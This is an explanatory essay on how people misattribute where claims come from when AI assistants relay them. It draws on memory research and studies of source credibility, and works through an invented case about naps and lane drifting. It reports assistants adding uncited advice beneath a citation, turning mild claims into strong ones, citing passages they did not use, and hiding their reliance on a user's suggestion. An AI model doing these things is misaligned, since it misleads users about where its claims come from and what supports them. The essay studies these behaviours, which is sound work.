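# How people misattribute the origin of claims in AI-mediated communication

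## Where a claim comes from when an assistant passes it on

Source misattribution is naming the wrong origin for a claim, as when someone reads a statistic in a newspaper and later credits it to a friend. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini create new opportunities for this mistake, because much of what they tell users about news, medicine or law is something other people found out and wrote down, reworded in a uniform style. A reader may think that the assistant established the fact, or that the idea was the reader's own. About one in ten American adults consult chatbots for news at least sometimes, according to a 2025 survey cited in Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*.

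Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of a communicator, to serve that person's goals. Gmail's suggested replies are a typical case. The paper expressly excludes bots such as Siri and Alexa, which don't represent another person. Taken strictly, the definition also excludes a chatbot that tells someone what a newspaper reported, since the newspaper didn't engage the chatbot to speak for it.

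Later work uses the term more loosely. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) includes any interaction in which AI systems help produce or transform human messages, and *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) applies the term to AI-written summaries of sensor data that older adults shared with relatives living elsewhere. The looser sense suits the study of misattribution better, because people can lose track of who made a claim whether or not that person asked for an assistant's help. It is also a small extension, since Hancock and colleagues already expected AI tools that work for the receiver of a message, much as an assistant does when it condenses an article for a reader.

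### A claim about naps

In an invented case, Marta Hellström, a sleep researcher, puts 120 nurses in a driving simulator at the end of a night shift. Half of them nap for twenty minutes first. She reports in a journal that the nappers drifted out of lane about 30 per cent less often, and adds that nobody has tested the effect on real roads. A newspaper, the Courier, covers the study under the headline "Short nap makes drive home safer for night workers" and doesn't mention the simulator until its ninth paragraph.

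Some days later Tom, a hospital porter, asks an assistant whether he should nap before driving home from a night shift. The assistant searches the web, finds the Courier's article and answers: "Yes. According to the Courier, nurses who napped for twenty minutes after a night shift drifted out of lane about 30 per cent less often. A coffee just before the nap makes it work better still." A link to the Courier follows the last sentence, but neither the article nor Hellström's paper mentions coffee.

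The 30 per cent figure is a relayed claim, meaning one that an assistant quotes, paraphrases or summarises from an identifiable outside source. Hellström, who made the claim, is its original source. The assistant is the proximate source because it delivers the claim directly to Tom. The Courier only repeats the figure, but it is the original source of the statement that the drive home becomes safer, a statement Hellström never made. The words "according to the Courier" and the link are attribution cues, which are parts of the text or interface that indicate where a claim comes from.

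Real chains are often longer. Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC stories. The best of them got more than 90 per cent right in a multiple-choice format, yet Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, and GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, so the low figures are partly due to compliance. Most of these systems reached the answer through other outlets, so even a user who notes the outlet an assistant cites may be a step or two away from whoever reported the fact first.

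Changes to a claim are hard to catch as it is passed along. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) argues that an AI agent relaying between two others makes repair impossible, because no party in the chain can notice a divergence that arose earlier. This is an inference from research on people, and it is too strong when an answer includes a working link, since Tom can open the article. But Tom would first have to suspect that something needed checking, and Hellström never sees what Tom reads.

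### Quoting, paraphrasing, merging and answering from training

If the assistant had put Hellström's sentence in quotation marks, both the content and the wording would be hers. Assistants sometimes attribute a quotation or a fact to the wrong person, but that mistake doesn't make the true origin any less clear.

In a paraphrase, the content is still Hellström's and only the wording is new, provided that the meaning survives. The results in *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to doubt that it always does. The researchers gave a language model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and asked it to argue for that position. A second call to the same model then tried to identify the position from the argument. Across 112 propositions, none of nine models recovered the starting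 position more than 70 per cent of the time at default settings. GPT-5.4 preserved "agree strongly" in 99.6 per cent of trials but plain "agree" in only 14.7 per cent. One of the main patterns of change was that mild positions came out strong. Writing an argument from a proposition and a position is a much freer task than paraphrasing an article, and some of the loss occurs when the second call reads the argument, so these figures don't estimate how often paraphrases go wrong. They do show how easily a mild position can become stronger when a model writes about it. If an assistant tells Tom that a nap *will* keep him safe, it is passing on a stronger claim than Hellström made, and the source of that stronger claim is whoever strengthened it.

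A claim's origin is harder to identify when the assistant merges sources. Suppose the assistant also finds a transport agency's page on drowsy driving among shift workers, and concludes from the two documents that naps at work would prevent many crashes. Each premise has a source, but the conclusion appears in neither document. One person might credit the assistant and another the two documents jointly, and neither would be plainly wrong. The origin is also hard to identify when sources agree. If three newspapers carry the nap study and the assistant retrieves all three, deleting any one of them would not change the answer.

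The remaining example is the coffee advice, which the assistant produced from its training without consulting a document. Its "source" could therefore mean two things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls an attribution corroborative if it points to a document whose content agrees with the output, whether or not the model was trained on that document. A contributive attribution points to training material without which the output would have been different. Web pages that agree with the coffee advice are easy to find, but there may be no single page that caused it, because if hundreds of pages repeat the advice, removing any one of them from the training data would not change the output.

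Models can attach a citation to an answer they already had, so a citation does not establish where a claim came from. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered correctly and cited a passage about Heath Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger passage was still available.

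Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's claims came from the retrieved passages or from its training. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original date instead of the false one, it had answered from training. Between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims they could test came from training, depending on the model, and in the four larger models at least 89 per cent of those claims had a citation anyway. All six models were small by current standards, and the share from training rose when the false date was further from the true one. The method also works only by creating a conflict between the passages and the training. In ordinary use the two mostly agree, and a claim may then have no single origin.

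The unnamed source can even be the user. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) added a suggested answer to each question and selected the cases where a model gave that answer with the suggestion present but rarely without it. They instructed the models to state what they had relied on, but nine of eleven frontier models named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of these cases. If Tom had written that he was wondering about a coffee first, the assistant might have presented his own idea to him as its advice.

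To measure users' mistakes about where a claim came from, an experimenter needs to know the correct answer. Quotations and faithful paraphrases have one. For claims merged from several sources and answers drawn from the assistant's training, the experimenter can fairly ask only a narrower question, such as whether the cited page contains the claim.

### Three roles inside one speaker

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) split the ordinary notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator, "the talking machine" in his phrase, utters the words. The author chose the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the party whose position the words express and who is committed to them. In casual talk one person fills all three roles. Someone who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator, and a conference interpreter speaks openly for a politician whose speech may have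 been written by a speechwriter.

People who quote others usually do more than relay their words, though. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a conversation in which a woman named Ann tells a story that includes a remark by her husband, Don. Ann animates the remark, while Don is its author and is responsible for it. Ann also takes a stance toward what Don did through the way she tells the story.

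O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, apply the scheme to written text and generative AI, and allow several parties to share a role. On that reading, the assistant animates every word of the answer to Tom. It also composed the sentence about lane drifting, but Hellström is the principal for the finding. The coffee sentence has an animator and an author but no obvious principal. O'Driscoll and McGreal hold that accountability for scholarly work must rest with a human being who stands by the text, and nobody stood by this sentence before Tom read it. The company that runs the assistant is one candidate for principal. Users' views may not help much in deciding, because in interviews by Jonas, Greussing and Taddicken (2025), reported in *Disentangling (hybrid) trustworthiness of communicative generative AI as intermediary for science-related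 information*, judgments of a chatbot's trustworthiness could extend beyond the interface to its infrastructure, its developers and the organisations behind it.

Goffman's scheme also suggests why readers might attribute a relayed claim to the assistant. Hearers commonly take "Shut the window" as the speaker's own wish, unless the speaker is answering a question such as "What did she say?", in which case they attribute the words to her. If a chatbot writes "Naps cut lane drifting by 30 per cent" without an "according to", a reader following the habits of conversation would take the chatbot for the claim's principal when it is only the animator. Goffman was describing talk between people, so experiments would have to test whether readers of chatbots do this.

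Origin, endorsement and responsibility can therefore belong to different parties. By opening its answer to Tom with "Yes", the assistant endorses a claim that originated elsewhere. If it had reported the Courier's story but called the evidence thin, it would not have endorsed the claim, though the origin would be the same. Responsibility can shift even when no one adds any words. In 2025 the BBC, on legal advice, cut a phrase about a corrupt president from its broadcast of a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that the cut made the BBC a joint principal of the broadcast version, though it had written none of it. An assistant that leaves out Hellström's caveat about real roads is in a similar position. So if Tom blames the assistant for misleading him, he may be right about responsibility, but his complaint doesn't show whether he knows where the finding came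 from.

### Misattribution, misreading and forgetting

Four errors are possible in Tom's case.

| Error | What Tom says later | Where the claim came from |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting the assistant with a relayed claim | "The assistant worked out that naps reduce lane drifting." | Hellström, through the Courier |
| Crediting the cited source with the assistant's addition | "The Courier recommends coffee before the nap." | The assistant |
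| Crediting the wrong publisher | "I saw the nap study in a BBC story." | The Courier's story |
| Crediting oneself | "I figured out on my own that a nap would help." | Hellström, through the Courier and the assistant |

The table omits "The assistant told me" because that statement is true. It correctly names the immediate source without making a claim about the original one.

The table also omits "I can't remember where I got that", because this is forgetting rather than misattribution. Tom still has item memory, meaning he remembers coming across the claim, but he lacks source memory, the memory of where, when or from whom he learned it. The difference matters in practice because a person who knows they have forgotten the source can look for it, whereas one who is sure it was the BBC has no reason to.

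A wrong answer a week later may come from misreading rather than forgetting. Tom may have skimmed past "according to the Courier", or assumed that the link after the coffee sentence covered the coffee claim. Researchers can detect misreading by asking immediately, "According to the answer you have just read, who reported that naps reduce lane drifting?" The choices should include "the answer did not say" and "not sure". *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) offers a partial model. Its participants judged who had produced a health dialogue written by an AI system, and the analysis separated wrong answers from uncertain ones. The share who correctly named AI ranged from 48.5 to 69.7 per cent, depending on the kind of dialogue. However, judging who produced a whole text is a different task from matching one claim to a source that the text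 names.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful procedure for the later test. Its 184 participants came up with ideas and wrote sentences about them, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, each participant saw 60 sentences, 20 of them new, and said whether they remembered working on each one. For each one they remembered, they said whether the idea and the wording had come from themselves or from AI. The first question tests item memory and the second tests source memory. The new sentences show how readily people claim to recognise something they have never seen.

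Studies of relayed claims need to list more possible sources and ask both "Where did you read this?" and "Who made this claim before it reached you?" Tom would be right to answer "the assistant" to the first question, but not to the second. Both questions need an "I don't remember" option. Without one, a person who remembers nothing about the source and guesses among four names will be wrong three times in four, and those errors will look like misattribution.

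If Tom names the Courier straight after reading but the BBC a week later, his memory has failed. If he names the BBC both times, he probably misread the source. Asking him early draws his attention to the source and may help him remember it, so a better design asks one group early and another late, then compares their error rates. Testing whether people wrongly credit themselves requires a question before the chat begins. Tom may have already known about naps, and unless someone asked him beforehand, researchers can't tell whether "I already knew that" is true.

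## How memory assigns a claim to a source

Source monitoring is the set of mental processes people use to judge where a memory or belief came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the main psychological account of it, the source monitoring framework, in *Source Monitoring*. In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Johnson and Mitchell explain that a memory typically has no tag specifying its source, so people infer the source from whatever features of the memory come back to them. On this account, when a colleague asks Tom where he heard that naps reduce lane drifting, he works out the answer, though he may feel that he simply looks it up.

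### From features to a source

Some of these features are perceptual, such as the look of a page or the sound of a voice. Others concern context (where Tom was, what time it was) or feeling (his relief at the answer). A memory can also include traces of mental effort, such as the effort of working out what "30 per cent less often" meant.

The inference depends on several steps, and any of them can go wrong. Tom has to take in the features while he reads, and his memory has to bind them to the claim and to one another, because a lone feature, such as a vague image of a phone screen, could belong to almost any memory. When he later recalls some of the features, he compares them with what he expects memories from different sources to be like and settles on the source that fits best. In *The cognitive neuroscience of source memory*, Mitchell and MacPherson (2017) give the example that if Chris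 has a deeper voice than Alex, a joke remembered in a deep voice probably came from Chris.

People can assign a memory to the wrong source even when they reason soundly. Memories of imagined events usually contain less perceptual detail than memories of real ones, and more traces of the effort of imagining, so people tend to take a vivid memory for something they saw. This inference is usually right, but Johnson and Mitchell point out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Someone who judges one of those dreams by its vividness will mistake it for a real event.

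Brain imaging gives this idea some support. In an experiment by Liang and Preston, which Mitchell and MacPherson review, source errors coincided with renewed brain activity for the content of the wrong source. Mitchell and MacPherson also describe "context borrowing", in which features of one event mix into the memory of a related event and produce a detailed, convincing false memory. If Tom reads the Courier most mornings, he might picture the nap story on its front page even though he only saw it in a chat. He would then name the right newspaper because of a false memory, and he would be mistaken about where he read the claim.

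An attribution cue such as "according to the Courier" is the closest an assistant can come to supplying a tag. On this account, though, the cue is one more feature that Tom has to notice, bind to the correct sentence and recall later. He could remember that the answer mentioned the Courier and still wrongly credit the paper with the coffee advice.

### Quick judgements and deliberate checks

Most source judgements are quick, and people often don't notice making them. Psychologists call these judgements heuristic. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* (Earhart and Roberts, 2014) gives the example of knowing who told you something because you recall it in that person's voice. Systematic judgements are slower and involve retrieving other memories and reasoning about what could have happened. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking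 to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.

People usually judge where a memory came from quickly, but they are more likely to check deliberately when a mistake would have serious consequences. Time pressure and lax standards also increase errors. Tom would probably give his colleague the first source that came to mind. If he were writing a safety notice for the hospital, he might reason that he hadn't opened the Courier that week and had asked the assistant about the drive home, so he must have read the claim in the assistant's answer. This kind of checking should help him identify the assistant more than it helps him identify Hellström, because he has no other memories of her to check against.

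A question can prompt people to make some of the source comparisons they fail to make unaided. Earhart and Roberts had 263 children aged four to eight watch a live science demonstration and a similar story on a laptop. Four to seven days later, an interviewer asked half of the children about one source at a time and had the other half consider both together. The children aged four to six were more accurate when they considered both. Those aged seven and eight were more accurate overall, and the question format did not affect their accuracy. A question that names both "the Courier" and "the assistant" might likewise help a user who would otherwise answer on impulse, but the older children's results are a reason to expect little benefit in adults.

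None of the experiments in the rest of this section used a chatbot, so any conclusion about Tom drawn from them is an inference. Each inference needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

### Similar sources in a uniform window

Sources are harder to tell apart when they resemble one another. In *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021) had 146 students listen to 70 words, each spoken by one of two people whose name and face appeared on the screen. Half of the students heard a man and a woman, Jakob and Susanne, and the rest heard two men with similar voices and faces, Jakob and Johan. After three minutes of arithmetic, the students saw the words in writing, mixed with 35 new ones, and for each word chose one of the two names or "new".

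The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from lucky guesses. Among students who heard each word once, the estimated probability of remembering who said a recognised word was 0.82 when the speakers were dissimilar and 0.42 when they were similar. Guessing hides part of this difference, because someone choosing between two speakers will be right about half the time. By these estimates, students named the wrong speaker for roughly 9 per cent of recognised words when the speakers were dissimilar and 29 per cent when they were similar. With four equally plausible speakers and the same poor memory, the 29 per cent would rise to about 44 per cent.

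A chat window makes sources more alike than Jakob and Johan were. If an assistant relays one claim from the Courier and another from a transport agency, both appear in the same voice, typeface and place, and only the publishers' names and the subject matter differ. Tom should therefore confuse the two publishers more often than if he had visited their websites. He should have less trouble remembering that he read both claims in a chat, because everything in the chat looks the same.

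To test whether the uniform look of a chat makes it harder to remember which publisher made a claim, researchers could show the same claims to one group in a chat answer and to another on the publishers' own pages, with the publishers' names equally prominent in both. If both groups named the right publisher equally often for the claims they recognised, the uniform look would not be the problem. That result is possible, since Symeonidou and Kuhlmann changed the voices, faces and names all at once, and their experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would identify sources with similar voices but clearly different names.

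In a second test, the students heard every word again, spoken by both speakers in turn, and once more chose who had originally said it. For similar speakers, source memory rose from 0.42 to 0.65, so some students must have stored a speaker's identity that they could retrieve from the original voice but not from the written word. A reader who saw the nap claim on the Courier's website might get similar help from seeing the Courier's layout again. Tom has no such memory to retrieve, because he never saw the claim in that layout. This reasoning would be wrong if showing the layout helped people who had only read the chat as much as it helped readers of the website.

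### Remembering a claim without its source

Item memory can survive when source memory fails because people can recognise a claim from less differentiated information, but need a more complete memory to name its source (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024, *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*). A vague sense of having met the claim before is enough for Tom to answer "Have you seen this?", but it doesn't help him choose between the Courier, the BBC and the assistant, because it fits all three.

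Symeonidou and Kuhlmann found that memory for a word (item memory) and memory for who said it (source memory) can change separately. Replacing dissimilar speakers with similar ones cut source memory by about half, but item memory fell only from 0.48 to 0.40. Playing each word twice raised item memory by about 0.1 whether or not the speakers were similar, but made no reliable difference to source memory in the written test. The repetition did strengthen what students had stored about similar speakers, but they couldn't retrieve it without the voices as a reminder. In the replay test, source memory for those speakers was 0.86 for words heard twice and 0.65 for words heard once.

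Researchers have also measured how quickly people recognise an item and how quickly they remember its source, by making them answer after varying amounts of time. Tanyas and colleagues report that people in these studies could recognise an item sooner than they could tell where it came from. Later analysts questioned the original result, but a follow-up with more time limits found the same order. The method can't show whether people start retrieving the source later or only finish later. In either case, someone who answers at once may have enough information to recognise a claim but too little to identify its source.

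People can also strongly recognize something without remembering where they encountered it. Psychologists call this the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon, after seeing someone on the bus and being sure you know them, but not realizing they are your butcher. Tom's certainty that he has seen the nap claim is therefore poor evidence that he knows where he saw it.

If these results carry over to assistants, a user who asks about naps on three different evenings will remember the claim better each time but will not get much better at naming its source unprompted. An experiment could test this by repeating relayed claims across several chats. If accuracy about the original source rose as fast as recognition of the claims, that would count against the prediction.

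### Divided attention and delay

A distracted reader seems likely to lose track of sources because, according to Johnson and Mitchell, the features that would identify the source may never become firmly bound to the rest of the memory if attention is elsewhere. They add that people make more source errors when they focus on their own emotions instead of the details of an event, which could apply to someone reading an assistant's account of a frightening diagnosis.

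In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) asked 102 people to play a police interviewer and watch recordings of five witnesses to the same nightclub assault. Each witness gave four details that no other witness mentioned. Half of the participants only watched, while the others also thought up and wrote down follow-up questions. After five minutes of number puzzles, everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the 20 unique details and said which witness had given each one.

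The extra task reduced accuracy about the details from 83 to 77 per cent. Accuracy about which witness was the source was 43 per cent without the task and 40 per cent with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, although participants given the task reported guessing more of their source answers. Source memory may already have been so poor that the task could not make it much worse, since picking a witness at random would have given 20 per cent. The witnesses were all women of similar age telling nearly the same story, so their similarity may have caused most of the errors. The study also had too few participants to rule out a modest effect of distraction.

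In *The Effects of Divided Attention at Encoding and at Retrieval*, Greene, Martin and Naveh-Benjamin (2021) found that a second task during study harmed source memory, though it harmed item memory more. A second task during the memory test harmed neither, which conflicts with Johnson and Mitchell's view that distraction at that stage also causes errors. In other research, people who were distracted while watching slides of a theft were more likely to misattribute details from later misleading questions to the theft itself.

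If Tom skims the assistant's answer while walking to his car, he will probably remember less of it. We don't yet know whether he will also misattribute more of what he does remember. Researchers could test this by giving half of their participants a second task during a chat, then counting source errors only among the claims that each person recognises. Based on Hanway's result, I expect the error rate would barely change, but I would be wrong if the distracted group misattributed a clearly larger share of those claims.

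Both groups of students and mock interviewers took their tests within minutes, so source memory can be poor even after a short delay. A longer delay should make it worse, because the features that identify a source fade. Research on eyewitnesses supports this indirectly, since it measures whether people accept a false detail rather than whether they name the wrong source for it. People accept misleading details from a credible source about as often after a delay as they do immediately, but they become more likely over time to accept those from a source with low credibility. This suggests that the link between content and source weakens.

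After a week, Tom is most likely to remember the features that all his chats share, such as the familiar window on his phone, and he can't use these to identify which publisher an answer relied on. His memory for the original source should therefore decline faster than that of someone who read the Courier's own page. Researchers could test this with separate groups of chat users and website readers, some tested immediately and some a week later. Equal rates of decline would count against the prediction.

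### Ease of reading

People process something more easily when they have encountered it recently, and they can mistake that ease for evidence about its source. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) describes an experiment by Kurilla in which participants studied words in two fonts. In the later test, some words followed a very brief, masked flash of the same word, which made them easier to read. Participants were more likely to say they had studied these words in whichever font the test used, whether or not they had.

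Ease of reading can also accompany correct answers. In the first of Huang and Shanks's own experiments, 48 students studied words in large or small type at the top or bottom of a screen. During the test, each word emerged gradually from behind a mask, and the students pressed a button as soon as they could identify it. Across the experiments, students were faster to identify words whose source they went on to name correctly. This correlation might arise because words a student had learned well were both easier to identify and easier to match to their source, but it does mean that ease isn't simply a cause of error.

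Kurilla's result suggests how Tom might come to credit the BBC. If he sees the nap claim again in the BBC's app, he will read it easily because he already knows it, and he may conclude that he first saw it on the BBC. If he sees it again in the assistant's window, he may credit the assistant instead. The effect could also distort research, since a memory test laid out like a chat might lead participants to answer "assistant" more often. Researchers could check by presenting the same test items in a chat layout to some participants and in a newspaper layout to others. If the layout made no difference to their answers, this concern would not apply.

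### Guessing from what a source would say

When people can't remember the source of a claim, they often choose one that would plausibly have made it. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* gives the example of American politics, where people expect a Republican to favour low corporate taxes. Someone who remembers a proposal for low corporate taxes but not the politician who made it will tend to guess that it was a Republican. *Source memory for advertisements* reports that people more often attribute statements to advertising when they sound less credible.

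Such guesses can go beyond the evidence. *Remembering others’ knowledge* describes an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which participants read about intelligent or unintelligent behaviour by people whose faces looked intelligent or unintelligent. The face matched the behaviour in 60 per cent of cases. When participants’ memory failed, they guessed that the two had matched significantly more often than that. People often remember information better when it defies their expectations. They may therefore be more likely to remember the source of a surprising claim, but especially likely to guess wrong if they forget it.

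People don't always rely on stereotypes. On the probability-matching account, which Arnold, Bayen and colleagues (2012) tested in *Hierarchical modeling of contingency-based source monitoring*, they guess based on how often they think each source supplied that kind of item. *Schema bias in source monitoring varies with encoding conditions* explains that, on this account, stereotypes should guide people's guesses when they haven't grasped the actual pattern or when the pattern they perceive agrees with the stereotype. Bell's participants went beyond the 60 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the account.

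The two kinds of guess lead to different mistakes about an assistant. If Tom knows that he gets nearly all his health advice from the assistant, he may guess that a half-remembered health claim began there, and so credit the assistant with Hellström's finding. If he has no clear idea how often he uses it, he may reason that a figure about lane drifting sounds like something from a transport agency, and so credit an agency that had nothing to do with the study.

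An experiment could test whether people misattribute claims because they guess a plausible source. An assistant would attribute each claim, at random, either to a publisher that readers would expect to make it or to one they wouldn't, and would attribute more claims to some publishers than to others. If people's errors favoured neither the expected publishers nor the frequent ones, plausible guessing would not explain them.

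## Whom users treat as the speaker, and whose credibility counts

What Tom later remembers about the nap claim depends partly on whom he thought was speaking when he read it. Researchers use the term "source orientation" for whom or what a user takes to be the communicator during an exchange. In the best-known theory of source orientation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people automatically respond to the nearest source, even though a message can have several layers of source behind it. In their account, television viewers react to the newsreader rather than to whoever wrote the bulletin, and computer users react to the computer rather than to its programmers.

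On this view, Tom responds to the assistant as he reads and gives little thought to the Courier, let alone to Hellström. Whether he also believes the assistant discovered the effect of naps is a separate question, which most research on nearest sources doesn't address.

### Responding to the computer

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who apply social rules to a computer are responding to the computer itself or to a programmer or other person they imagine behind the screen. In the first study, every participant had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the people who had written the software. If computer users think of the programmer anyway, this information should make no difference, but the two groups responded differently.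 A second study replaced the programmer with a hypothetical "networker", another person supposedly at the other end, and again found differences.

These results are good evidence that people don't normally picture a programmer while they use a computer, but they don't show that people think the computer came up with whatever it displays.

The same two researchers came closer to that question in *Conceptualizing sources in online news* (2001), in which 48 people read the same six news stories. Different groups were led to believe that the stories had been selected by news editors, the computer terminal, other users of the news service, or (after a sham selection task) the participants themselves. Their perceptions of the stories varied with the supposed selector, although the size of the differences is uncertain because each group had only about a dozen people. Participants had no reason to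 think that the terminal had written the news, so a source can apparently affect how people see a story even when they don't think it is the author.

### What users think is on the other side

In Andrea Guzman's 2019 interview study of voice assistants such as Siri, users felt they were communicating with technology and not with a human being, which supports Reeves and Nass in one respect. But users differed over which technology it was. Some thought they were talking to the phone itself, and others to an assistant that was separate from the phone and spoke through it. "The nearest source" can therefore mean different things to two people using the same device.

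In November 2019, interviewers asked 24 Dutch speakers to try customer-service chatbots, without telling them what they were using, and then asked what they thought was behind the replies. Two believed they had been in touch with a person. One of them, a 78-year-old woman who had used a police chatbot for noise complaints, said that "Police officer Wout" had answered her. The other 22 decided, some after hesitating, that the replies were automated, many because the replies came quickly or failed to answer the question. They described the source as a robot, a digital assistant, an algorithm, a system or a server. Some of the chatbots opened with a line identifying them as chatbots, but several interviewees paid attention to it only once the interviewer asked.

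People also talked about the chatbots in ways that could mislead a researcher. A 64-year-old man kept calling the chatbot "Nina", and when the interviewer pointed this out, he replied, "Nina is a computer for me. Computers can have a name too."

With ChatGPT, the list of possible sources is longer. Jonas and colleagues found that interviewees sometimes extended their judgments of trustworthiness to the developers and organisations behind a chatbot. They describe such systems as perceptual hybrids and argue that it remains unclear whom or what users mean when they say they trust one. Solomon and Wash's (2014) model distinguishes between being aware of a source, paying attention to it and engaging with it. A user may be aware that a company runs the assistant, but pay no attention to the company while reading and engage only with the assistant.

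Reeves and Nass thought that people respond to the nearest source automatically and can't report doing so. If that's right, an interviewer who asks what is behind a chatbot prompts a thought that the user may not have had during the chat. This is a fair objection to the evidence from interviewees who mentioned algorithms and servers. It works less well for the two women who thought an employee had answered them, since the nearest source they perceived was a person who didn't exist. The theory has to be revised to refer to the nearest source that the user believes in, which makes it harder to predict whom a given user will respond to.

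The Dutch interviews are also limited as evidence about relayed claims, because the chatbots of 2019 mostly gave standard answers on behalf of the organisation that ran them. When a shop's chatbot gives a parcel's location, the shop is both the original source and the party behind the chatbot, so the user has no outside source to lose track of.

### When two sources are visible

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy people judge a source to be. When an assistant's answer names a newspaper as its source, a user could believe the answer because they trust the newspaper, the assistant, or both.

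The standard experiment on this predates chatbots. In *Source cues in online news*, Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011) had 231 students read online news with two banners, one for the portal that delivered the story (the proximate source) and one for the publication it came from. The portal was either Google News, which served as the credible one, or the Drudge Report. The publication was either the New York Times or the National Enquirer. The researchers also varied how involved readers were in the story, giving a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Highly involved readers took both the portal and the publication into account, while less involved readers relied mainly on the portal.

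Credibility also passed from the publication to the portal, but not the other way. According to Pennsylvania State University's account of the experiment, *Online news portals get credibility boost from trusted sources* (2012), students thought better of a portal when it carried a story from a trustworthy publication and worse of it when the publication was untrustworthy. A credible portal did nothing for a publication with a poor reputation. If assistants work the same way, Tom's assistant gains credibility by citing the Courier, but the Courier gains none from being cited. An assistant could gain even more than a portal does, because it writes its own sentences instead of passing on other people's articles, and readers may count clear writing in its favour.

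In a later experiment, participants read an article either on a news website or in a Facebook post where a well-known celebrity had shared it. On the website, people who found the news organisation more credible were more likely to agree with the article's position. When the celebrity had shared the article, the organisation's credibility did not predict agreement among readers for whom the story had no personal relevance. This fits the results of Kang and colleagues, but the finding depends on how credible each reader found the organisation, and people who trust an outlet may already share its opinions.

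People seem to underestimate how much they are influenced by whoever shares a story. The American Press Institute describes a 2016 survey in which 66 per cent of Americans who got news from Facebook said their trust in the outlet behind a story made a big difference to whether they believed it, and 48 per cent said the same about the person who shared it. The researchers then tested this by showing 1,489 adults a simulated Facebook post about health news. Aleteia (2017) reported that the sharer tended to matter more than the news organisation, the reverse of what people had said in the survey.

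Other experiments contradict this result. In *Who Posted That Story?*, Oeldorf-Hirsch and DeVoss (2019) asked 233 students to rank ten news outlets by trust and to list their closest and least close Facebook friends. Each student then saw what looked like a real post from one of those friends, linking to a story from the outlet the student trusted most or least, with the full article underneath. Students found the story somewhat more credible when it came from the trusted outlet, but how close the friend was made no overall difference.

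The paper also reports that a story from a distrusted outlet did better when a close friend shared it than a story from a trusted outlet did when a distant friend shared it. That would be evidence for the influence of the proximate source, but the reported direction is probably an error. The statistics for this comparison are consistent with the paper's other results only if the story from the trusted outlet did better, in which case they match almost exactly.

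Oeldorf-Hirsch and DeVoss cite an experiment by Hu and Sundar (2010) in which the credibility of health information depended mainly on its original source, not on who had selected it. Among 702 people who used a simulated Facebook timeline, trust in the news media had a small effect on a story's credibility, and trust in the person who had shared it had none. However, *Social Media and Trust in News* found that sharing a story on Facebook changed its credibility, most of all when politicians had shared it, so the kind of intermediary matters.

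The role of involvement is also unsettled. In *Tell Me Who Your Sources Are* (2019), highly motivated readers found articles more credible when a news organisation shared them on Facebook than when a friend did, while readers with little motivation rated the two alike. If readers with little motivation always relied on the nearest source, the difference should have appeared among them instead.

A proximate source may sway people when it has a relevant reputation, which would reconcile these results. Google News is known as a place to get news, and a politician has a reputation relevant to a political story. Most people's friends have no particular reputation on school shootings or the Nobel Prize in economics, the two topics that Oeldorf-Hirsch and DeVoss used. An assistant is more like Google News than like a friend, which suggests that its reputation would sway people.

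However, people who consult an assistant have usually chosen the topic. Tom asked his question because he was about to drive home tired, so he probably cares more about the answer than a student does about a story handed out in an experiment. Going by the 2011 results, he would probably weigh the Courier's credibility as well as the assistant's. Someone who asks out of idle curiosity, or who comes across the claim in an answer about something else, would probably rely more on the assistant's credibility.

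### The machine heuristic

Some researchers expect people to trust assistants more than human sources because of the machine heuristic. This is the belief that machines give more objective information than people because they follow fixed rules and have no emotions or interests of their own. A reader who applied it would trust the nap claim more from an assistant than from a nurse who had read the same article.

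Recent comparisons with health professionals mostly contradict this. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults the same kinds of advice from a registered nurse called Nurse Dobson, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice concerned eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs. Across the first two topics, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The two AI systems' ratings did not differ reliably, even though one was described as a medical specialist.

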